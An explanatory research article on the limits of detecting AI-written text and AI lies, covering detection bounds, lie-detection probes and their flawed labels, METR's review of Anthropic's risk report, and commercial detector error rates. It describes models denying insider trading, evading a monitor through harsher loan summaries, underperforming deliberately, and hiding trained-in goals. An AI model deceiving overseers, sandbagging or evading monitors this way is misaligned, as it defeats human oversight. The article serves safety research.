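Here x is one possible text, P_A(x) is the probability that the AI source produces that text, and P_H(x) is the probability that the human source does. The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and Σ means the sum over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. As *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains, TV is also the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities for the same event, such as the text belonging to a particular set.

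At a given threshold, a detector flags a particular set of texts. Its detection rate and false-positive rate are the probabilities that the AI source and the human source give to that set, so the gap between them can't be larger than TV:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this to derive a limit on the AUC. They gave the detector the highest detection rate it could have at each false-positive rate, and took the area under the resulting curve:

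AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.1, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, only slightly better than guessing. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best possible detector would catch at most 11% of AI text. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The bound doesn't show that present detectors fail, because it doesn't give a value for TV. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models get better at imitating people, but they acknowledge it is extremely hard to estimate for real text. Their estimates cover only simplified GPT-2 output and a toy dataset. Chatbots are also not trained simply to imitate the average writer, and their overuse of certain words is one sign that they don't.

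Detector results can give a rough minimum for TV. Pangram flagged 97.4% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from the older articles and none of the human originals, so TV between those two kinds of text is probably close to 1. This is weak evidence about other kinds of text. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human text (P_H) or of AI text (P_A). A novelist and a scientist working in a second language, for example, write differently. A high TV also doesn't show that any particular detector works well, because a detector may perform far below the limit that TV sets.

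More text can make detection easier even when the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is small. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 as the collections grow, provided the two sources differ at all. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it. This helps someone checking a social media account with thousands of posts, all from the same source. A teacher with one short essay can't use this result, but could ask for earlier drafts or have the student explain the argument. The bound for the essay alone doesn't apply once the teacher has that extra evidence.

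## Establishing that an AI model meant to deceive

Labeling an AI model's statement as deceptive depends on what the model believed when it made the statement and what it was trying to achieve. Nobody has a record of either, although researchers can keep records of who wrote an essay.

A model can say something false because it is mistaken. The statement is a lie only if the model believes it to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) notes that a lie in this sense can even be true, because a model with a mistaken belief may assert the opposite and happen to be right. A novelist writes many sentences she knows to be false without trying to fool anyone. A lie is strategic deception only if the model tells it to create a false belief that helps bring about some outcome.

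Smith and colleagues argue that researchers often can't tell these cases apart in the examples they use to test detectors. In one popular example, a language model plays Alpha, a trading bot, and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If Alpha trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. A denial looks like strategic deception, but to label it that way, a researcher has to rule out that Alpha answered out of habit, was performing a role, or sincerely believed its answer.

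### Habit or strategy

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception. A stick insect's body fools predators, but the insect does nothing to fool them and can't stop. In conditioned deception, an animal reacts to its situation by instinct or habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play, may only have learned that the door opens when it whines. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts to influence what someone else believes. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to think she has a good hand and fold. Smith and colleagues worry most about tactical deception by AI, such as a model underperforming on a test because it reasons that a poor score will get it released.

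A dog owner could test for a habit by acting sceptical. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, it is probably not thinking about what the owner believes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly recommends varying an AI's incentives and oversight to see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers could rerun Alpha's scenario with a boss who has already read the message containing the tip. If Alpha still denies everything, the denial looks like a learned response to accusations. If Alpha lies only when it could get away with it, it is more likely to be lying strategically, though it could also have learned a more complicated habit.

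A model can successfully conceal something out of habit, without meaning to deceive. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. The summaries alone don't show whether the model planned this or training simply made it harsher about some applicants.

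### Playing a part

The trading scenario gives the model an elaborate character to play. An actor who lies on stage isn't deceiving the audience, and if the model treats Alpha's boss as fictional, it may not intend to deceive anyone real.

Some evidence suggests that models see such scenarios as fiction. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of AI honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a thriller, describing its own posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini what job the person who wrote each prompt probably had. It often guessed AI safety or machine-learning researcher for MASK prompts, but seldom for prompts from real users. The question itself may have made Gemini suspicious, so these guesses don't prove that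 it was suspicious while answering the President.

An apparent lie can also be an attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it did this to frustrate the user. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

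### When the prompt changes the belief

Researchers often establish what a model believes in one conversation and assume that it believes the same thing in another. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that it was Qwen, a different company's model. When a user told Gemini to stop role-playing and describe itself, it still claimed to be Qwen. When the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, Gemini usually responded to the same request by giving its real identity. A plausible system prompt therefore seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case a benchmark that counted "I am Qwen" as a lie would be penalising a sincere mistake.

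In Alpha's case, the tip is in the conversation, so the model has clear evidence that it received one. Its reason for trading is less certain. Suppose Alpha tells the boss it bought the shares because of market trends, but the same model, shown the log in a neutral conversation, says the tip was the reason. A researcher who labels Alpha's answer a lie because the two accounts conflict could be wrong, since the boss's question could have led the model to a different but sincere account of the trade, as happens when people rationalise.

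Smith and colleagues think that beliefs are harder to establish in language models than in animals. An observer who knows what an animal wants and sees what it does can often work out what it believes. Animals mostly want things like food and safety, but it is unclear what language models want, if anything. A chatbot also only produces text, so there is no other behaviour to compare with its words. Alpha is a better subject in this respect because it made a trade.

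### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues assess five workarounds, and think that all of them are useful but none is enough.

Researchers could ignore intent and label only statements that the model believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this, and accept three kinds of evidence of belief. The conversation may contain the contrary fact, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model says it passed. The model may give one answer in a neutral setting and another under pressure. Or its developers may have trained it on data that it could only have learned to predict by knowing the fact.

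The contrary fact in the conversation is the strongest of these, because anyone can check it. But role-play, habits and changed beliefs can make falsehood labels unreliable too, and these labels miss deception that uses true statements. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions, since a deceiver may eventually have to say something false. Probes also seem to be worse at detecting subtler deception. In *AgentDecept*, at a 2% false-positive rate, the probe for false claims caught 56.8% of its targets, while a combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation caught only 35.9%.

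A falsehood label can also be based on the wrong statement. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know of any rodents in the building. The model admits they do, but invents a pest control company and says the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK labels the answer honest because it checks only the model's claim about whether the staff know of rodents.

Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. If Alpha writes that it will hide the tip from its boss, there is little doubt that it means to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, but they count as honest every deception that the model doesn't write down. A detector that only picks up written plans to deceive would then get a perfect score, and nobody would learn whether it could catch a model that kept its plans out of its reasoning.

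Training a model to deceive gives researchers more control, but they still have to establish what it believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice has probably just learned a response to the name. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of openly available models with trained-in secrets and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they were supposedly hiding.

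Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, then trained 13 models. Some treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. To check whether these models had merely memorised the denial, the researchers gave them unfamiliar tasks in which gender mattered. For example, one model was asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French and chose the feminine "allée". Models with a secret about the user's gender used the gender they had been trained to assume on 60% of such tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. This is good evidence that the models believe the user has that gender, but it doesn't prove that a model holds the belief at the moment it denies it.

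Cooney and colleagues point out that all such work is circular. To include a lie in a test, researchers must first show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore contain only lies that some method already exposes, which excludes those that are hardest to detect. Confessions don't solve this, because a model can confess falsely. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model with none of the hidden traits in question, confessed to them in response to 17.5–20% of the questions about each trait.

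Cases from ordinary use don't rely on artificial scenarios, and an agent's actions can contradict its words. But real cases usually have more possible explanations than staged ones, and Smith and colleagues think current models may not deceive strategically in ordinary use at all. They still favour this research because a detector of a specific harmful behaviour, such as tampering with tests to make them pass, would be useful whatever the model intended.

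The remaining option is to build detectors on simple lies and hope they also work on strategic deception. They may, but Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can check this without confirmed examples of strategic deception. Researchers can at least test whether detectors built on one kind of simple lie work on another, and results so far are mixed.

### How a linear probe works

Most of these tests use linear probes, the simplest kind of classifier that reads a model's activations. A typical one works like this:

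1. Researchers have the model process factual statements under two kinds of instruction, one telling it to be honest and the other telling it to deceive.
2. At one layer of the network, they record the activations for each token (a word or part of a word). These form a long list of numbers, *h*.
3. They fit a weight for each number, so that the deceptive examples score high and the honest ones low.
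4. For a new response, they compute a score for each token and average the scores.
5. They run the probe on ordinary responses and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed.

In the common version that uses logistic regression, the score is

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define one direction in the space of possible activations, and the score depends on how far the activations lie along it.

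The probe will use any difference between the two sets of examples that helps to separate them. That difference could be a representation of deceiving someone, but also of playing a dishonest character or obeying an odd instruction. The fitting procedure can't distinguish these if they always occur together in the training data.

### Tests on staged and prompted lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known test of such a probe in 2025, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The method called for one average score per response, but the code set the threshold using pooled token scores from all the responses, so the 1% rate applied to tokens rather than responses. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on the role-playing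 scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Both figures also depend on the labels. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), which reused four of the datasets, reports that GPT-4o labelled each response honest, deceptive or ambiguous. The ground truth is therefore another model's classification of how a model behaved in a fictional scenario. In Cooney and colleagues' version, the threshold was set using honest answers to everyday instructions. An honest answer from Alpha to a suspicious boss would be a harder test, like the close non-matches in the FBI fingerprint study.

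Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on the role-playing scenarios, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on the other three datasets. Its AUC was 0.87 when Alpha had to confirm a false account of its trade, 0.71 when it had to report on the trade, and 0.61 when a model deliberately underperformed. Probes trained on each of these datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but training on role-play had fitted the probe to the wrong signal.

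Deception may have no single internal signal for a detector to find. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments for wrong answers to factual questions. Their best probes were over 90% accurate, while probes on the smallest models did no better than chance. They also found many directions in the models' activations that carried information about deception, from 20 in one model to nearly 100 in others. A probe that relies on a few of these directions may detect one kind of lie and miss another.

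Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim took a more practical approach in 2025, asking how much a monitor with access to a model's activations improves on one that only reads its text. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this study as evidence that probes do at least as well as text monitors on many tasks. But the study also used the trading scenario, so doubts about whether Alpha is really deceiving anyone apply to its results.

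Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to cover a wider range of lies. Its models lie about their identity, the user's gender, the answers to hazardous questions, and whether they know how to do something dangerous. The labels mostly come from comparing a model's answer with what it says or does elsewhere, which assumes that its beliefs stay the same. According to Cooney and colleagues, existing detectors performed close to chance in many of these settings.

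In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a probe partly on invented, exaggerated and incomplete answers and tested it on four sets from the benchmark. On lies about the model's identity, its AUC was 0.76 or 0.84, depending on the layer. On false denials of dangerous knowledge, it was 0.14 or 0.13, so honest answers usually scored higher than lies. Reversing the scores would make the probe a good detector of these denials, but only someone who already knew which answers were lies would know to reverse them. Moustafa and colleagues did not measure detection at a strict false-positive rate.

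The labels in Liars' Bench may also be part of the problem. Cooney and colleagues checked the hazardous multiple-choice questions using a model without the usual safety refusals. It disagreed with the labels on 13% of the answers marked honest and 34% of those marked as lies. If all the disagreements were labelling errors, a perfect detector would seem to miss 34% of the lies and wrongly flag 13% of the honest answers. But whether a model lied depends on what it believed the answer to be, not on whether the answer key is correct. Cooney and colleagues say they don't know how much the errors affect published results.

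### Tests on models with trained-in secrets

Cooney and colleagues compared lies their own models were prompted to tell with lies the models were trained to tell. They set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
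|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe like Goldowsky-Dill's | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall comes from the thresholds. The probe similar to Goldowsky-Dill's still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but the threshold set using ordinary conversations barely separated the two. A developer would need labelled lies of the right kind to set a better threshold.

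A language model that read the written reasoning was the best at detecting the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this detector because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results from probes in a similar test. They trained larger probes, which read several layers and many tokens at once, on about 153,000 conversations. Another language model disagreed with fewer than 1% of the labels. The researchers then asked eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, whether they had particular goals. Two models could give the same denial, one lying and the other telling the truth, so the text alone couldn't reveal the lie.

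The probe's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at maths. Written reasoning again helped determine which denials counted as lies. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two replies is a much simpler method, but it did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. The test is therefore better evidence that these models' lies can be detected than that detecting them requires a large probe.

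Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe's low score on the maths model may not reflect a flaw in the probe, because the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. When the conversation included an example of the model's deliberate mistakes, the AUC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but the example also made the lie easier to detect by showing the model evidence against it. If researchers can attribute a detector's failures to wrong labels, they need evidence of what the model believes that doesn't come from the detector.

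Another of their models secretly steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with free users. When the prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt identified a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, those denials aren't lies, and the probe was right not to flag them. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would wrongly conclude that it was safe for business customers too.

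### The polygraph's laboratory evidence

Polygraph researchers had a similar problem with staged lies. A polygraph records bodily reactions such as sweating and breathing while someone answers questions. In a typical laboratory study, some volunteers commit a mock crime, such as taking money from a drawer, and then deny it. The researchers know who is lying because they assigned the roles.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, all of them about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. But government agencies also wanted to use the polygraph to screen employees and job applicants, without knowing what, if anything, those people might be hiding. The council found only one field study that directly addressed the accuracy of screening job applicants, and that study was flawed.

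A volunteer who denies a mock theft is following instructions, has one recent event to hide, and loses little if the examiner catches him. A real suspect may be terrified, and so may an innocent one, so the false-positive rate could be higher than any measured in the laboratory. In real cases, the evidence of who lied is often a confession. An examiner who sees signs of lying will press harder for one, so guilty people who pass the test are less likely to confess and appear in the data. Cooney and colleagues' circularity is similar, because lies that nobody can expose never enter the test.

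The National Research Council concluded from the basic science that the polygraph could at best be an imperfect instrument, but could not determine from that science how imperfect. Better laboratory scores did not answer that question. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed later research on one common questioning technique. Supporters claimed it was at least 90% accurate, but the review found that the research had hardly improved and that the council's conclusions still stood. The technique did better than chance, but its error rate was unknown.

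A model told to lie is much like a volunteer in a mock crime. AI researchers do have some advantages, because they can rerun a conversation thousands of times, change one detail and record everything that happens inside the model. This let Cooney and colleagues measure how far detection accuracy fell from prompted lies to trained ones. But the trained lies were staged too, and nobody has measured accuracy on a model that developed a secret goal by itself and had reasons to hide it.

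### METR's review of Anthropic

AI companies already make claims about their models that depend partly on whether hidden deception would have been detected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (goals or behaviour contrary to what the developer intended) that it doesn't know about. Anthropic bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its own assessment of the current ones.

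METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

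This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their doubts match Cooney and colleagues' finding that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Reassurance based on models' limited capabilities will also weaken as models improve, even if the detectors stay as accurate.

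## Measuring error rates for AI-text detectors

Researchers can measure an AI-text detector's false-positive rate without judging anyone's intent, by running it on thousands of texts written before ChatGPT and counting how many it flags. Yet recent tests have found false-positive rates from 0% to 68.6% for commercial detectors. Small samples explain a little of this spread, but most of it comes from differences among the detectors and among the texts tested.

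### What a test without errors shows

Suppose a detector has a true false-positive rate of p, and researchers run it on n human texts. If its errors are independent of each other, the chance that it flags none of the texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a detector's true false-positive rate is above 3/n, it has less than a 1 in 20 chance of making no errors on n human-written texts. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a detector must therefore classify about 3,000 human texts without an error. The number of texts needed rises to about 4,700 if it makes one error and about 7,750 if it makes three.

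In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each. The passages were all written before 2022 by 99 well-known writers, five from each, and were split evenly among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-generated, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%).

For Pangram and GPTZero, the upper bound is 3/495, or 0.6%, if the passages are independent. Epoch acknowledges that they aren't fully independent, since five come from each writer and some of those come from the same work. If a writer's style is what triggers a detector, it will tend to flag all five passages or none, and the last four add little information. In the extreme case only the 99 writers count, and the bound is 3/99, or about 3%. Statisticians handle the cases in between with an effective sample size:

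effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of passages per writer, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same writer's passages, from 0 (errors are independent) to 1 (the detector gets all of a writer's passages wrong or none of them). With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 495 passages are equivalent to 165 independent ones, and the bound is 1.8%.

A test with no errors can't show what ρ is, but the admissions data in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* offer some evidence, because each applicant submitted five essays. Pangram labelled 2.8% of the 2022 essays "AI" or "mixed", and 11.9% of applicants had at least one such essay. If the errors were independent, the share of applicants would be 1 − (1 − 0.028)⁵, or 13.2%. If an error on one essay always meant errors on all five of that applicant's essays, it would be 2.8%. The observed 11.9% is close to 13.2%,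 so errors clustered only weakly by writer. This suggests that Epoch's bound is nearer to 0.6% than to 3%, though five essays on different questions may be less alike than five excerpts from one novelist.

Clustering also affects how researchers should collect passages. If the effective sample size is the number of writers, supporting a claimed error rate of 0.1% takes 3,000 writers. Collecting five passages from each would mean 15,000 passages, but one from each would support the claim just as well.

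Originality.ai made 19 errors on 495 passages. If the passages were independent, its true error rate would be between about 2.5% and 6%. But 16 of the errors were in fiction, where the rate was 10%, compared with about 1% for blogs and scientific writing. Those 16 errors could have come from as few as four of the 33 fiction writers, so the detector may have trouble with a few unusual styles rather than with fiction in general.

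A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population, such as well-known writers when the detector will be used on first-year students. The admissions essays are a better sample for anyone screening graduate applications, because real applicants submitted them. Among essays from the three years before ChatGPT could have affected them, GPTZero wrongly gave its high-confidence "AI" label to 0.1% to 0.3%, and Pangram wrongly gave its "AI" label to 0.1% or fewer. Per applicant, the rates were 0.5% to 1.4% for GPTZero and 0.2% to 0.5% for Pangram.

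### Missed AI text depends on the request

Epoch also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write two passages for every author. One imitated the author's style, and the other answered a short, plain request on the same topic. To stop detectors from relying on format, Epoch removed titles and headings. It also had to truncate GPT-5.5's overlong passages, so it trimmed the endings of other passages to match.

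| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Style-imitating AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 (under 1%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |

A "mixed" verdict counts as a miss here. Counting it as a detection would lower the last column to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

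The misses were concentrated in scientific writing, where the three products missed 24% to 29% of the imitations, compared with 1% to 5% in fiction. Pangram did worst on scientific passages by Gemini, missing 16 of 33. Because the sample is so small, its true miss rate on such passages could be anywhere from about 32% to 65%.

A developer that tested its detector only on text from plain requests could truthfully report that it misses 1% of AI text or less. A representative sample is harder to choose for AI text than for human text. Old essays show how students wrote before ChatGPT, but no comparable archive exists of the requests students now make to chatbots. Epoch's two conditions give a range of miss rates, and the rate in a real classroom depends on how its students use chatbots.

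### Thresholds and policy caps

Jabarian and Imas tested the same three companies' products in 2025, along with an older open-source classifier. Half of their 1,992 human-written passages came from novels published before 2000. The rest were news articles, blogs, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Four language models wrote a counterpart to each passage.

At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai about 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and the open-source classifier 95%. The upper bound on Pangram's false positive rate is 3/1,992, or 0.15%, provided the novel excerpts are independent. The bound for any one genre is much looser. With only 100 restaurant reviews, for example, the true rate could be as high as 3% even if none were flagged. The detectors also did worse on shorter texts. Among restaurant reviews of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged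 2.5% and GPTZero 3.3%, and Originality.ai returned no score for some short passages.

The choice of threshold had a large effect on how much AI text a detector missed. At 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the text by Claude Opus 4. With a separate threshold for each genre, it missed at most about 4% in any genre. Jabarian and Imas chose these thresholds to maximise the detection rate minus the false-positive rate (Youden's J). For Originality.ai, the best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés.

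To give each product its best chance, Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the correct labels for the same passages on which they then measured the errors. This is a reasonable way to compare products whose scores mean different things, but a teacher can't do it and should expect somewhat worse results. Youden's J also treats a false accusation and a missed AI essay as equally bad, which few schools would accept.

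Under Jabarian and Imas's alternative, a "policy cap", an institution first chooses the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate, such as 0.5%. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay within that cap and compares how much AI text each one misses. The institution therefore decides how many false accusations it can accept before it sees which detector performs best. Jabarian and Imas found that only Pangram could meet a 0.5% cap without missing much more AI text. At their strictest cap, 0.01%, Pangram still missed only about 1% of the text from most of the models, while GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly.

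However, the sample is too small to test that strictest cap of 0.01%. One false positive in 1,992 passages is already a rate of 0.05%, so a detector meets the cap only if it flags none of them. Even then, the upper bound on its false positive rate is 0.15%, fifteen times the cap. If someone sets the threshold just above the highest score among the 1,992 passages, a new passage of the same kind has a 1 in 1,993 chance of exceeding that score, which is about five times the cap. An institution that needs a rate of 0.01% has to test its threshold on tens of thousands of new human texts.

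### Why the results differ so much

The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a test by Seth Layton, Bernardo Medeiros, Kevin Butler and Patrick Traynor for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They ran five popular commercial detectors on about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT's release, and on counterparts to each paper written by language models. False-positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and false-negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%.

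The five detectors judged the same 6,000 papers, and their false positive rates ranged from 0.05% (about three papers) to 68.6% (about 4,100). Chance can't explain a difference that large, so it must come from the products and their settings. Two of the five did well. For the detector with the lowest rate, three false flags in 6,000 papers puts an upper bound of about 0.13% on its true rate. That bound is tighter than Epoch's sample could support, but it applies only to security papers. The university's account doesn't name the products, so a journal that owns one of the five can't tell from it which result applies.

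Layton and colleagues also found that a small change in the language model's instructions made its papers much harder to detect. They concluded that the detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". Traynor added that current tools can't measure how much academic writing is AI-generated. The effect of the changed instructions supports his claim, because estimates of AI use will be too low if AI text often escapes detection. It is weaker evidence about false accusations, because changing the AI papers doesn't change any genuine paper's score, although it does lower the positive predictive value.

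This is consistent with Epoch's results and those of Jabarian and Imas, because each test measured particular products on particular texts. Even the same company's product can get very different results. In 2025, Originality.ai flagged at most two or three of Jabarian and Imas's 1,992 passages at a threshold of 0.5, although 1,000 of them were from novels. In 2026, it flagged 16 of Epoch's 165 fiction passages. The company may have changed its model in between. Epoch's passages were also about half as long and came from more recent short fiction, and Epoch used the product's default verdict instead of a numerical cut-off. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and researchers would need to vary them one at a time to find out.

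Stowe and Patil (2026) found in *Spotlights and Blindspots* that the ranking of detectors changed a lot with the dataset and the measure of performance. The detector that wins one benchmark may therefore be the wrong one to buy for another kind of text. Overall, the detectors did poorly on new human-written texts in high-risk domains.

Error rates for the same detector can differ simply because one is measured per document and another per sentence. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, claims a false-positive rate below 1% per document and below 4% per sentence, according to Pudasaini and colleagues. At 4% per sentence, a human essay of 25 sentences would contain one wrongly flagged sentence on average. A teacher who treats any flagged sentence as evidence of cheating would therefore have a much higher error rate than the per-document figure.

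### Errors that fall on particular writers

An average can also hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose a tenth of a university's students are non-native English speakers, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of their essays but only 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is 0.59%, which meets a promise of "below 1%", but non-native speakers would have written about 85% of the wrongly flagged essays.

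Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) made this worry famous with *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated and about 5% of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays drew flags from all seven detectors, and 89 of the 91 drew a flag from at least one, so a school that ran all seven and acted on any flag would have accused almost every TOEFL writer.

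Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Chatbots tend to produce predictable text, and so do people writing with a limited vocabulary. But the two groups of essays also differed in topic, the writers' ages and the reason for writing, so a second experiment changed only the wording. The average flag rate rose from 5% to 57% when ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, and fell from 61% to 12% when it enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays.

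These rewritten essays are no longer purely human, so under some definitions the detectors were right to flag the simplified American essays. That reasoning explains the TOEFL result less well because, as Schnell points out, help from an AI made the detectors more likely to classify those essays as human.

The 61% figure is out of date. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors used GPT-2, which was already an old model. Schnell warns that the findings may not apply to current systems. According to Epoch, GPTZero still uses perplexity, while Pangram is a trained classifier that does not.

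*Style as a Confound* (August 2026) uses 135,389 pairs of original and edited texts. Both texts in a pair come from the same non-native English speaker, which avoids comparing different groups of writers. On the 104,752 originals from 2018 to 2022, the 13 detectors had false-positive rates ranging from about 0% to 100%. Binoculars flagged at most 0.1% of the originals, while a detector that scores text by how highly a language model ranks each of its words flagged all of them.

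The 100% rate is largely a result of the method. The 13 detectors produce scores on different scales, so the researchers converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied a cut-off of 0.5, which they deliberately didn't adjust for individual detectors. The word-ranking detector gave the average manuscript a score of 0.98, which suggests that 0.5 was the wrong cut-off for it. These rates describe the detectors as the researchers set them up, and are weak evidence of how well they could do with better cut-offs.

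Comparing the two versions of each manuscript is more informative. After editing, the share of manuscripts flagged by the MAGE classifier fell from 21.9% to 8.9%, while the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 24.7% to 30.1%. The author and the content stayed the same, so the polishing must have changed the scores. The size of these changes depends on the cut-off, because a detector that already flags everything can't flag more.

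Many of the shifts were small. With so many pairs, almost any difference is statistically significant, but the changes reached the usual standard for practical significance in only seven of the 13 detectors. The amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in how far scores moved. The study tested no commercial products and included no native speakers, so it doesn't show that native speakers fare better. The documents came from Wordvice, a company that sells editing and employs one of the three researchers.

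The best recent evidence on commercial products is the admissions study, which found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. For the versions of GPTZero and Pangram it used, that rules out anything like the 61% rate reported in 2023. Small differences are much harder to rule out. In a group of 2,000 essays, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about two wrong flags and a rate of 0.2% about four, and chance alone often produces a gap that size. The lower a detector's error rate, the more essays it takes to show that the rate is equal across groups.

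### What a report of an error rate must state

Someone deciding whether to rely on a published error rate needs to know:

- the product, its version and the date of the test;
- the threshold or setting, how the testers chose it, and which verdicts they counted as flags;
- what "AI-generated" meant in the answer key, including how it treated mixed authorship;
- whether the rate is per sentence, per document or per person;
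- where the human texts came from, who wrote them, their genre and length, and whether the maker could have trained on them;
- which models wrote the AI texts, and in response to what kind of request;
- the number of errors, texts and writers, with a confidence interval that allows for several texts by one writer;
- the same counts for each group of people whom the detector will judge;
- who ran the test and whether they had a stake in the result.

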